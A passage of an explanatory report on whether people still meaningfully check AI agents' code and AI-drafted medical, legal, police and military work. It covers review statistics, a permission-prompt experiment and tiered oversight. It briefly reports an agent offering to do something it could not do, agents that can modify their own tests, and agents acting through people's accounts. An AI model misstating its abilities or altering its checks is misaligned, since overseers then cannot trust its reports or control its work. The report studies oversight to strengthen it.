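| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rates look low because reviewers on GitHub can comment without approving or rejecting. Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent.

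These figures give more weight to people who reviewed a lot, but the average reviewer's own approval rate also rose, from 30.5 per cent in the first half of their reviews to 36.6 per cent in the second. The rise may reflect habituation, though only about half of the reviewers (52 per cent) became more approving, while 28 per cent became less so and the rest did not change.

Agents' pull requests also waited longer for a review. The median time from opening to review rose from 3.9 hours in the reviewers' earlier period to 13.5 hours in the later one. This measure includes time spent in a queue, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers took greater care. Yu and colleagues thought a growing backlog was the most likely explanation, which would fit the example of Mara's 300 minutes.

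### The comparison with human code

These reviewers had changed how they treated agents' code in particular. For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7 per cent of the agents' changes and 37.8 per cent of the human ones. By June, the rate for human changes had fallen to 29.1 per cent, and the rate for agents' changes was about 10 points higher. General leniency or tiredness should have raised approval of human code as well.

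The comparison is rough. It follows the whole group from month to month, because too few individuals had enough reviews of both kinds to track each person over time. It also cannot separate habituation from improvement in the agents, whose makers released updates during 2025. If the updates reduced mistakes, reviewers should have approved more of the agents' code but no more human code, which is the pattern in the data. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct measure of the code's quality.

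Yu and colleagues nevertheless favoured habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most. They argued that people who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. But the number of comments depends on how many faults the code has as well as on how hard the reviewer looks for them. Better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, because someone who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to write.

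Their other evidence is more helpful. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. Agent updates reach everybody at about the same time, so if better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. The typical size of a pull request also hardly changed, so length did not make the later ones easier to review. But each reviewer gained experience as the months passed, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate over such a short period. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, in which case experience would have led to better code.

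Some independent evidence suggests that agents deserved more trust. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers undid commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 32 per cent less often than commits by people. However, Claude Code accounted for less than 2 per cent of the reviews by the 400 people Yu and colleagues studied. Developers also undo only the mistakes they notice, and nobody at Mara's shop would have undone the gift card rule during its first month.

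The study gives good evidence that experienced reviewers approved more of the agents' code, and much weaker evidence that they read it less carefully than they should have. The difference matters for how many bad changes get through, since a better agent writes fewer of them, but it matters less for the reviewer's control over any particular bad change. If Mara has correctly learned that 98 out of 100 changes are fine, she has less reason to search for the other two, and she may approve them as readily as someone who has stopped paying attention.

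### Who reviews the agents' work?

Yu and colleagues could study only changes that somebody had reviewed. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. AI systems alone had reviewed another 23 per cent, and a person visibly took part in the remaining 16 per cent.

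These figures may not mean that people have largely stopped checking. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that a person had taken part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of the agents' changes and 30.8 per cent of the human ones. Many of these projects had never discussed most of their changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a similar finding by Khelifi and colleagues that the median pull request had no comments on particular lines, whoever had written it. A person can also read a change closely and approve it without commenting, so a lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

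People's role in the reviews differed more. Among reviewed pull requests, people did all the reviewing for 25 per cent of the human changes but only 8 per cent of the agents'. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 per cent of the comments on human code. These instructions are evidence that people intervened, but weaker evidence about whether anyone had judged the change as a whole.

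AI systems have taken on much more reviewing. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found fewer than 100 AI-reviewed pull requests from AI agents in the first quarter of 2025 and roughly 80,000 in the third quarter.

Agarwal and colleagues also analysed review records from 2,860 public projects, and the results depend heavily on the method of counting. The table gives average shares across projects for merged changes.

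| People who took part in the review | Agents' changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who wrote the change or told the agent to make it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' code gets more independent review than human code depends on whether the agent counts as the author. If it does, the person who gave it the task is an independent reviewer, and 65.5 per cent of the agents' changes had one, compared with 48 per cent of the human changes. If the agent is only a tool, that person was checking their own work, and the share of agents' changes with an independent reviewer falls to 25.4 per cent.

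The second way of counting seems safer for control over the result. Unlike Mara, the person who gave the agent its task knows what it was asked to do. But they may also overlook in review whatever they forgot to ask for. If the shop's manager had asked for stricter refund rules and been the only reviewer, they might never have thought about gift cards at either stage.

### Is checking getting better or worse?

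Agarwal and colleagues found a trend that seems to contradict habituation. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' changes without human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12 per cent, close to the steady rate of about 14 per cent for human changes. Developers may have merged agents' code freely at first and then begun to treat it like any other code.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anybody reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers did once they had started. Both trends could occur in the same project. If Mara's shop began requiring a person's approval for every agent's change, the share without a review would fall to zero, and Mara would have more reviews to fit into the same five hours. The studies also cover mostly different months, since Yu and colleagues' data end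 at about the time the unreviewed share began to fall.

Evidence from AI companies' own public projects fits this explanation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that another person formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without visible AI use, a rate that held steady. The rate for pull requests with visible AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave equal weight to each contributor rather than to each pull request, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. For "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group, the rate fell below 30 per cent. People still reviewed most changes overall, but they were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code.

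Leaving some changes unreviewed can also be sensible. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, projects that merged some changes without review did so for 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 per cent of their bug fixes. These projects seem to have focused review on changes where a mistake would matter most, although a careless change to a test can let later mistakes through.

### Fewer conversations, but longer ones

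Some results suggest that people scrutinise AI code more than human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. When people reviewed AI-generated code, the conversations had 11.8 per cent more rounds than when they reviewed human-written code. Yet Agarwal and colleagues found that 50.2 per cent of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9 per cent of pull requests from humans.

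Both can be true because Zhong and colleagues counted only conversations that had already begun. A pull request that nobody commented on does not lower their average. For example, take 100 agents' pull requests and 100 human ones, and suppose that each one with any comments has a single conversation. Zhong and colleagues' average was 1.76 comments for human code, so 11.8 per cent more is about 1.97:

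human code: 62.1 conversations × 1.76 comments ≈ 109 comments

agents' code: 49.8 conversations × 1.97 comments ≈ 98 comments

Conversations about the agents' code are longer, but the code gets less discussion overall. The totals are only an illustration, because real pull requests often have several conversations and the two studies used different projects.

The agents also wrote some of the extra comments. When a person comments on human code, the author may fix the code without replying, whereas an agent usually replies. In one conversation of 16 turns, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then later admitted that it could not create one. The conversation ended with the reviewer wishing that the agent would say so "*before* you offer to do something that you cannot do". The reviewer was paying attention, but spent much of the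 effort finding out what the agent could do. Of the conversations about agents' code, 17.5 per cent led to a related change straight after the reviewer's opening comments, compared with 47.6 per cent for human code.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports a modest tendency for projects to merge agents' pull requests faster, but does not describe this as a substantial reduction in review effort. A quick merge can mean that nobody reviewed the code, or that a reviewer checked it promptly and found nothing wrong.

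Developers say they are stricter with AI code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61.1 per cent wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human one. When some doubt remained, 43.9 per cent would block the AI's change, but only 19.4 per cent would block a person's. These answers contradict the review records less directly than they seem to, because people can demand more from AI than from a colleague and still demand less than they did six months ago. They may also have been describing what they do when they have time to think about a single change, and a growing queue leaves them less of that time.

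Records of human checking are becoming less reliable. The editor company Zed built a tool in which developers review changes while talking to the agent, and turned off pull requests for the tool's code. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes to that code, and none of their reviews would appear in a study of pull requests. Records can also overstate human checking. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology company where agents acted through people's accounts, so an approval under someone's name did not show that the person had given it.

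### One dangerous command

An experiment can avoid many of these problems because the researchers know which answer is right. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports a test of permission prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers did coding work in an environment made for the study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

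Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that can replace most permission prompts. It allows actions that it classes as safe and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's own working environment. The published figures imply the following results:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
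| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89 per cent. If a command had needed approval from both, the two together would have caught

937 + 6 = 943

or 89.6 per cent. Adding the check to the human would have prevented 800 more dangerous commands, while adding the human to the check would have prevented six.

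The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the commands that it blocked. If they had been equally good at catching every command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people too. A second safeguard is most valuable when it catches mistakes that the first one misses, and these testers caught few of them.

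They also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's blocking rate did not fall. This is closer to direct evidence of habituation than anything in the GitHub records, because the commands were dangerous whenever they appeared, so better agents cannot explain the decline. Tiredness might explain part of it, but the result for an organisation would be much the same, since its developers also get tired.

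### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands are routine. The experiment is better evidence of whether people check, because every tester had one prompt that they should have refused.

The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they do not automatically accept everything it presents. A plan describes what the agent would do, and users can compare that with what they wanted. A permission prompt may concern one technical command in the middle of a long job, when refusing it would interrupt the work. Prompts are also far more frequent than plans, and Anthropic wrote that developers may face dozens or hundreds a day.

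The comparison does not prove that people check plans better than commands. Plans may deserve rejection more often, and a user may reject a plan because they have changed their mind. No one tested how many users would notice a deliberately bad plan.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. They presumably decided that the prompts weren't worth the interruption. A tool that offers human approval can therefore run commands that no one has reviewed. Given how little the testers caught, these users may have lost less protection than it seems, but those who switched off the prompts can't refuse a dangerous command before it runs.

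### How far the experiment reaches

The testers were not working on their own projects and could not lose their own files, so they may have been less careful than a developer with something to protect. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The gap is too wide for a moderate difference in vigilance to close. Developers who caught four times as many as the testers did would still have caught only 54 per cent.

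Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and auto mode lets the agent work for longer without waiting for a person. In the same article, it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans and told customers that business users who had adopted it shipped about 25 per cent more pull requests. Anthropic chose the test and published the results itself. It did not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because a useless check that blocked everything would also have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands.

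Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This makes it less likely that the experiment's artificial setting fully explains its result. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The harm was also graded by an AI model rather than a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

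The experiment is a much better guide to permission prompts than to Mara's job. A command that deletes a company's data is dangerous at almost any company, so a check can recognise it with little information about the user's aims. The agent had permission to edit the file where it added the gift card rule, and the shop could easily have reversed the edit, so there was no obvious reason for auto mode to block it. Like Mara, the check would have needed the refund policy to detect that the rule was wrong.

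## What happens when AI drafts medical, legal, police and military work?

Doctors and lawyers have let serious errors through in work that AI drafted for them. It is harder to tell how often this happens in policing or war. Few police drafts are public, and as of September 2026 the Pentagon had not released its findings on the most serious recent military case.

Some of these approvers, unlike Mara, can compare the draft with what they remember. A doctor who signs a note heard the conversation it describes, and a police officer who signs a report was at the scene. But a lawyer has to look up the cases in a brief, and a military officer who approves a target may never have been near it.

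### Replies to patients

Many patients now write to their doctors through online portals, and some hospitals use AI to draft the replies. A doctor or nurse can edit a draft, send it as it is or ignore it.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which 20 primary-care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccines, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

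20 doctors × 4 faulty drafts = 80 chances to catch an error

At least 13 doctors missed each of the four errors, and 15 missed the child's condition, so in total the doctors missed at least 54 of 80 chances to catch an error. Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor caught all four errors. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use.

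The doctors may have been less careful because no real patient would read the replies. The figures also don't show how many would have missed the child's condition writing without AI. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so the doctors had plenty of reason to become suspicious.

In practice, staff have mostly ignored the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4 per cent of them between October 2023 and August 2024. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial elsewhere in which staff used 17.5 per cent of the drafts and sent only 2.6 per cent with little or no editing. In another trial, doctors who received drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying.

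The task probably explains much of the difference. The doctors in the simulation had to work from the drafts, whereas doctors in a clinic can write a reply from scratch if they dislike the draft. Staff who ignore four drafts out of five are not approving everything. However, these figures come from 2023 and 2024, and staff may use more of the drafts as the drafts improve. The figures also don't show how many errors remained in the drafts that staff sent.

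Even an ignored draft takes some time. In New York, the AI wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a much larger project, in which researchers used 146,000 real conversations between patients and doctors to judge AI-drafted replies.

### Notes of consultations

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record, which the doctor then edits and signs. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who used a scribe for two months in 2024. The doctors rated 356 drafts and found that 18 per cent left out something that belonged in the note and 11.5 per cent included something nobody had said. In 5.3 per cent of the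 drafts, an uncorrected error could have caused serious harm. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the doctor's plan.

The scribe's vendor could supply editing records for 960 notes, and doctors had left 143 of them, or 14.9 per cent, completely unedited. If serious errors were as common in those notes as in the rated drafts, about eight patients would have one in their records:

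143 × 0.053 ≈ 7.6

That is probably too high, because 68 per cent of the rated drafts had no faults at all. Doctors could have left 143 good drafts alone and corrected all the bad ones. The share of unedited notes is therefore weak evidence of carelessness unless somebody also checks the notes. The variation between doctors is more worrying. One doctor changed an average of 1.9 per cent of the words and another changed 69.3 per cent. Differences in the drafts seem unlikely to explain so wide a range, though some of it may be a matter of style.

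Most edits are not about style, though. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 edited notes from another Californian hospital. Of 713 edits, 40 per cent concerned tests, procedures or other orders, and 27.3 per cent concerned medication, while only 7.2 per cent changed the tone or the degree of certainty. One doctor corrected "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 milligrams. These doctors were evidently checking facts, but the sample left out notes that nobody had edited.

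Some errors are much easier to catch than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic whose AI scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Any cardiologist who read the draft would notice that. The same scribe drafted "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment. This error is harder to catch because it reads like ordinary medical advice, even though a cardiologist would not normally give it.

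Missing information is even harder to catch, because there is nothing on the page to correct. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, makes this point but also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. Clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which would add up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor with 20 patients.

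The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the province had approved 20 vendors of AI scribes even though its own evaluators had found inaccuracies in notes from most of them. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that, in simulated consultations, nine of the 20 scribes invented information and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The auditor, Shelley Spence, recommended that clinicians confirm they have reviewed a note before the system finalises it. This would stop notes from entering the record without a clinician's confirmation, but a doctor in a hurry could still confirm a note without reading it.

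Health systems will also struggle to find out how many errors remain. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 drafts by three commercial scribes, using some AI models to propose errors and others to try to refute them. Between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on how strict the standard was. A hospital that chose its own standard could therefore report very different error rates without lying.

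### Court filings

In law, AI can draft a brief (a written argument to a court), and a lawyer signs it. The most notorious error is a citation to a case that does not exist.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists as a June 2023 decision by a federal court in New York. A passenger was suing an airline over an injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without having read the cases it cited. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, the two men at first stood by them and submitted the supposed text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

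The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that lawyers may properly use a reliable AI tool, but that existing rules give them a "gatekeeping role" in ensuring their filings are accurate. Under those rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind the argument. LoDuca's trust in a colleague of many years was no defence. The rule resembles the strict reading of the tracing condition, because being able to check isn't enough.

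The ruling was widely reported, but lawyers and other people have gone on filing invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about them:

| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | about 712 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The first count comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the second from TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the third from Vaquill, a legal technology company, which reported that 1,492 of the cases were American. The database grew by about five cases a day over this period:

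(2,184 − 712) ÷ 285 days ≈ 5.2

The count is not an error rate. It includes cases where people represented themselves and no lawyer signed the filing. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, and part of the growth may come from Charlotin finding older decisions. The total could be rising even if lawyers check more carefully than they did in 2023, because far more of them now use AI.

Some courts have made the duty more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites a 2025 article in which specialised legal research tools, designed to look up real sources before answering, still gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Lawyers therefore have to check the authorities even when they use a tool made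 for legal research.

Checking that a case exists takes only a moment in a legal database, and Charlotin has built a program that does it automatically. Checking that a real case supports the argument takes much longer, because somebody has to read and understand the case. If software removes the invented cases, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that only a careful reader would notice.

### Police reports

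Several companies sell software that drafts police reports from body-worn camera audio. The best known is Axon's Draft One. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that the officer who attended must review and finalise the draft. Supporters mainly promise that the software will save officers time. Little public evidence exists on how long officers spend on the review or how many errors they miss.

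California regulates AI-assisted police reports under Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed in October 2025 (Gov1, *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*). Every page must disclose that AI wrote the report in full or in part and name the program (LCW, *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, 2025). The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct" (statute text on ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws). The agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.

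The California Legislature defined the first draft as the document produced solely by AI. This draft helps trace which statements came from the officer, since the signed report alone does not show that.

Suppose a police report drafted by AI says that a driver reached for the glove box. The AI may have written that sentence, perhaps because the officer can be heard shouting "Stop reaching!", and the officer left it in. Or the officer may have added it, from memory or after watching the video. The draft might also have included the driver's explanation that he was getting his insurance papers, which the officer then deleted. A defence lawyer would want to ask very different questions in these three situations, but would need the first draft as well as the signed report to tell which had occurred.

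The bill's author said in a California State Senate press release that agencies must also identify the footage used to create the report. Anyone investigating a disputed sentence can then trace it from the recording through the AI's draft to the officer's version. This provides the backward link that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted, which was missing when Mara's name was simply recorded on an approval.

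Lawmakers also had to decide whether the draft counts as the officer's own account. If it did, a defence lawyer could present every correction as a change of story, so officers might leave mistakes uncorrected. An amendment summarised by the California Legislature provides that a draft is not the officer's official statement, which makes it safer for officers to correct one.

The records would let researchers measure how much officers change the AI's drafts by comparing them with the final reports, as Guo and colleagues did for medical notes. They cannot show whether an officer read the sentences they left unchanged, or whether reading the AI's version first altered what the officer remembered.

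### Targets in Gaza

In war, AI can propose a target and a plan of attack for an officer to approve. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in a report on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male, even though the system was thought to be wrong about one time in ten.

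An officer who worked at that speed without a break would approve 180 people in an hour, about 18 of them wrongly. Checking that the target was male would catch only the errors in which the system had picked out a woman.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. No outside body has published records that could settle the matter, so the 20-second figure still rests on anonymous testimony reported in the press.

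### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. By press counts, the attack killed 150 to 175 people, about 120 of them children. The American military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield and suggests which unit should strike a target and how, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

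In September 2026, there was still no official public finding on why the school was hit. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States was still investigating. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command, which ran the operation, declined to say whether AI had a role. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. In *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported on 13 July that members of Congress wanted the findings published.

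Press reports give a fuller but unconfirmed account. NPR (2026) found from old satellite images that the school was once part of a naval base and was walled off between 2013 and 2016. American target lists may still have shown it as a military building. The Decoder relayed a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the analyst's note went unseen, partly because the military's computer systems were not connected.

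The reports differ on AI's role in the school strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review who listed overreliance on AI, outdated intelligence and staffing cuts among the causes, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. Both accounts could be true if people relied on the system for checks that analysts used to do themselves.

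Palantir denies responsibility, saying there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's Claude model was also part of Maven at the time, according to The Decoder. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether Claude had played any role in the strike. If the companies whose software was involved cannot say publicly what it did, outsiders cannot trace the decision.

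Speed may have mattered even if the software worked as designed. Semafor reported that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. The Decoder put the number of targets suggested on the first day at roughly 1,000. If a single team had reviewed them all, it would have had less than a minute and a half for each:

1,440 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 1.44 minutes each

Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each target. The military has not said how many people reviewed targets or how long they took.

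More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look for newer information. Semafor noted that a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Comparing old and new satellite images would have revealed the walls and a separate entrance. A careful officer who looked only at the target file could therefore have approved the strike in good conscience, just as Mara could have spent an afternoon checking the refund code against an outdated policy. The tracking condition was not met because the target list had stopped matching the facts years before anyone approved the attack.

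### What goes with better checking?

The approvers' working conditions differ in ways that should affect how well they check.

| Work | Time pressure | Approver's expertise | Feedback on errors | Personal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High, with full inboxes and many notes a day | High. The doctor also heard the consultation behind a note. | Slow. A patient or another doctor may notice. | The doctor answers for what they sign or send. |
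| Law | Moderate. Deadlines are usually days or weeks away. | High, but the lawyer must look up each case. | Often quick and public, because opponents and judges check. | Fines and public criticism by name |
| Policing | Varies with the shift | The officer was at the scene. | Depends on whether anyone contests the report | The officer verifies the facts by signature. |
| War | Sometimes very high, with reports of seconds or minutes | Trained, but dependent on other people's intelligence | Slow and often secret | Spread along the chain of command |

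Expertise alone is weak protection against errors in AI drafts. All 20 doctors in the messaging experiment were qualified to recognise a blood clot or a diabetic emergency, yet most missed the clot and most missed the emergency. The two lawyers in *Mata* were also experienced.

Time pressure may affect the severity of mistakes more than their frequency. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. The 7 per cent understates how often wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

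People may also check better when they expect to find errors. Nearly two-thirds of the speech-recognition drafts contained clinically significant errors, and human review removed them from most of the affected notes. Most of the drafted messages were fine, and the doctors who edited them caught at most 26 of 80 errors. The researchers suggested that the good drafts had made the doctors less vigilant. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the pattern fits the results for permission prompts, where testers caught fewer dangerous commands after a long run of harmless ones.

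The evidence on personal liability is mixed. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, doctors said they edited the notes partly to reduce their legal risk. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes three doctors who reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work but saved no review time, because they were responsible for the reports and still verified everything. Three doctors are far too few to establish an effect. Lawyers also face personal penalties, but the number of invented citations has kept growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

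A penalty can make people check only if they expect somebody to discover the mistake. In court, the other side can look up every case and has a strong motive to do so. Most patients cannot tell that a reply has missed something, and people living near a target cannot inspect the file. Faster feedback would therefore probably improve checking, but none of these studies tested this by telling some approvers about their errors and not others.

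## How can people keep control without reading everything?

People can control work they haven't read if they make the important decisions themselves and can reliably check the rest. Programmers have worked this way for decades with compilers, which translate readable code into the instructions a processor runs. Hardly any programmer reads those instructions. Mara's shop needs something similar for the changes she has no time to read.

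### What replaced reading machine code

Fortran, introduced in 1957, replaced large amounts of hand-written machine code. Ferris and Bonilla described how computer scientists found other reasons to trust a compiler's translation once checking every instruction became impractical. Computer scientists proved compilers correct, starting with a small one in 1967. They also wrote standard test programs, checked individual translations against the original code, and ran random programs through several compilers and compared the results.

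People can therefore stop inspecting every line without giving up control. But a compiler has an easier job than a coding agent. A programming language has definite rules, so the source code largely determines what the translation must do. The manager's request for stricter refund rules left much undecided. Nobody could test whether the agent had carried it out correctly until someone decided what should happen to customers with gift cards.

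Ferris and Bonilla added that agents, unlike compilers, may modify their own tests. Alenezi (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, considered agents different in kind from earlier tools because they can write, review and revise software with little human involvement. When programmers stopped reading machine code, they still read the source code. With an agent, people may have only a one-line request to read in place of the code, unless somebody writes a plan, a policy or a set of tests.

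### Matching scrutiny to risk

The simplest way to save reading time is to focus on the work where mistakes would do the most harm. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes three levels of oversight for code that agents write in regulated industries such as banking.

| Level | Which changes | What a person does | Kang's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code for functions that a regulator treats as strategic | Approves the approach before the agent writes any code, then approves the release | Lowering the threshold for a loan |
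| 2 | Code that affects customers directly, or indirectly if it also uses personal data or is irreversible | Approves the release | Adding a date filter to a banking app |
| 3 | Low-risk internal code | Steps in if monitoring detects a problem | Making an internal tool retry after a failure |

The refund change belongs in level 2. It affects customers directly, but a shop's refunds are not a strategic function in this sense. The agent would write and test the code by itself, and a person would approve the release. That is roughly what happened, so Kang's system would have changed little for Mara. The Bank of Thailand, whose policy Kang used as a model, treats the approval of transfers as strategic. At a Thai bank, a similar change to who gets money might be in level 1, and somebody would have to approve treating gift cards as a sign of fraud before the agent wrote the rule.

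The shop could copy the bank and put every change to who gets paid in level 1. This would protect the reviewer's knowledge and ability to intervene where customers have the most to lose. Some developers already make a similar distinction. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' writing, lists payments, authentication, data deletion and database migrations as areas that need particularly strong human ownership.

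Under Kang's rule, an uncertain classification should move a change to a stricter level. But the published procedure puts anything that affects customers directly into level 2 before it checks for uncertainty. If nobody at a bank was sure whether a customer-facing change was strategic, the change would stay in level 2.

Over time, a type of task can also end up at too light a level. Kang would let a type of task move to a lighter level after 20 clean releases in a row, if people had rejected fewer than 5 per cent of the changes and a compliance team agreed. A busy team might reach 20 releases within days, but the shop took a month to discover the wrongful refusals. A low rejection rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped looking. To guard against this, Kang proposed tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers modify the work.

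Kang estimated that the three levels would preserve 84 to 97 per cent of the speed of agents working without oversight. The middle estimate assumes that 70 per cent of changes are in level 3 and keep 98 per cent of their speed, 20 per cent are in level 2 and keep 85 per cent, and the rest are in level 1 and keep 55 per cent:

(0.70 × 98) + (0.20 × 85) + (0.10 × 55) ≈ 91 per cent

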